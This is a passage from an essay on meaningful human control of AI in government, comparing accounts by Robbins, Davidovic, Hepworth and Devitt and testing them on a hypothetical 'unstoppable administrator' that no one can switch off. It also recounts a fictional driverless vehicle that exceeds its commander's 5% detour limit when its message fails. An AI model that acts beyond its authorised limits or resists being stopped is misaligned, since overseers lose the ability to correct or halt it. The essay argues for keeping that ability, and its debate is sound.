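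If people must be able to stop the system, someone has to control the switch. A minister who could halt all payments alone would have power over everyone who lives on them. Hepworth and colleagues object that military systems that rely on a continuous link to a human operator give the enemy something to jam or attack. The switch for a country's tax system would similarly attract hackers and people planning a coup. A state could let the commissioner suspend one type of decision for a few days, and require a vote in parliament for a full shutdown. That would protect the switch from abuse but make it slower to use in an emergency.

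### Does control mean one thing?

Some critics doubt that any general pair of conditions can settle such questions. Kozlovski cites the philosopher Scott Robbins, among others, for the point that "meaningful human control" is still vague and contested in law. Robbins considers what each word might mean. "Meaningful" might describe the human, who has to be qualified, or the control, which has to be more than nominal. It might also refer to the things in life that people should not leave to machines. The human might be a designer, an operator, a government or the person about whom the system decides. They might control the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the choice to use AI at all.

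Robbins thinks the 2018 account captures only a narrow sense of meaningful human control, in which a machine decides in a human-like way because it responds to human reasons, and no human has to take part in any particular decision. This describes tracking fairly, but it leaves out tracing, which does require a person.

For public decisions, Robbins's approach would mean specifying who needs control over what. He recalls Eyal Weizman, who investigates war crimes and lost his permission to enter the United States without a visa when an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. An analyst did not know why and wanted 15 years of his travel history to find out. Weizman could clear his name only by giving up his privacy and that of the people he had met. Robbins wants outputs that operators can check and legal limits on where governments use AI at all. By his standards, the operators of the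 unstoppable administrator might be well informed even though the government has lost control over whether to use it.

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, objects that people demand control without explaining what it is for. She identifies five purposes and argues that each calls for different institutions. The last column applies them to the unstoppable administrator:

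| Purpose | What control requires | The unstoppable administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | A human wherever tests show that one reduces errors | Acceptable until it develops a fault |
| Responsibility and accountability | A clear assignment of responsibility, or an explanation of the decision | Has a commissioner who cannot act |
| Morality and dignity | On most accounts, a human as the last link before a person is killed | Fails if some civilian decisions also need a human |
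| Democratic engagement and consent | People who understand enough to agree or object | Lets them object but not withdraw |
| Institutional stability | Sometimes only the appearance of control | Could pass with a switch connected to nothing |

Her approach explains why sensible people could disagree about the administrator, since someone who mainly wants accurate payments has little to complain about. In a parole system, she would want risk scores to have few and evenly distributed errors, and prisoners to be able to challenge the score in their own case. People also need different kinds of explanation. A user concerned with safety, for example, may only need to know when not to trust the system.

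Davidovic includes institutional stability among the reasons for human control without deciding whether it is a good one. For systems that exercise public power it is a bad reason, because citizens who wrongly believe a system can be stopped will not ask for a way to stop it. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), she calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can control military AI. Public agencies would also benefit from one, and it should list stopping a system as a separate form of control.

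Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with "meaningful human command". They take the idea from mission command, in which an officer sets the goal and the limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to consult him about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, the detour around it adds 7%, and the vehicle's message to him does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and he approves the decision afterwards.

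For those few minutes, the vehicle resembled the unstoppable administrator. It followed the commander's deeper reason, to save the soldier, but nobody could have called it back. The story ends well because the commander agreed. Hepworth and colleagues propose command only for the armed forces, and it would suit public decisions poorly, because a tax office that exceeds its legal powers for a good reason has still acted unlawfully, even if a minister approves later. They also seek accountability at the level of the whole unit, which in a ministry could bring back the problem of many hands.

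An earlier version of the idea suits government better. Devitt (2023), also in a chapter called *Meaningful Human Command*, starts from advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they can no longer decide. Commanders would similarly authorise a system's actions in an "advance control directive", after studying its behaviour in simulations slowed down or speeded up to a human pace. A parliament could do the same for an AI administrator, for instance by ordering it to suspend any type of decision in which more than a tenth of appeals succeed. But patients can normally revoke a care directive while they can still decide for themselves. A public that hands its administration to AI can still decide for itself, so it should also be able to revoke its directive without the administrator's cooperation.
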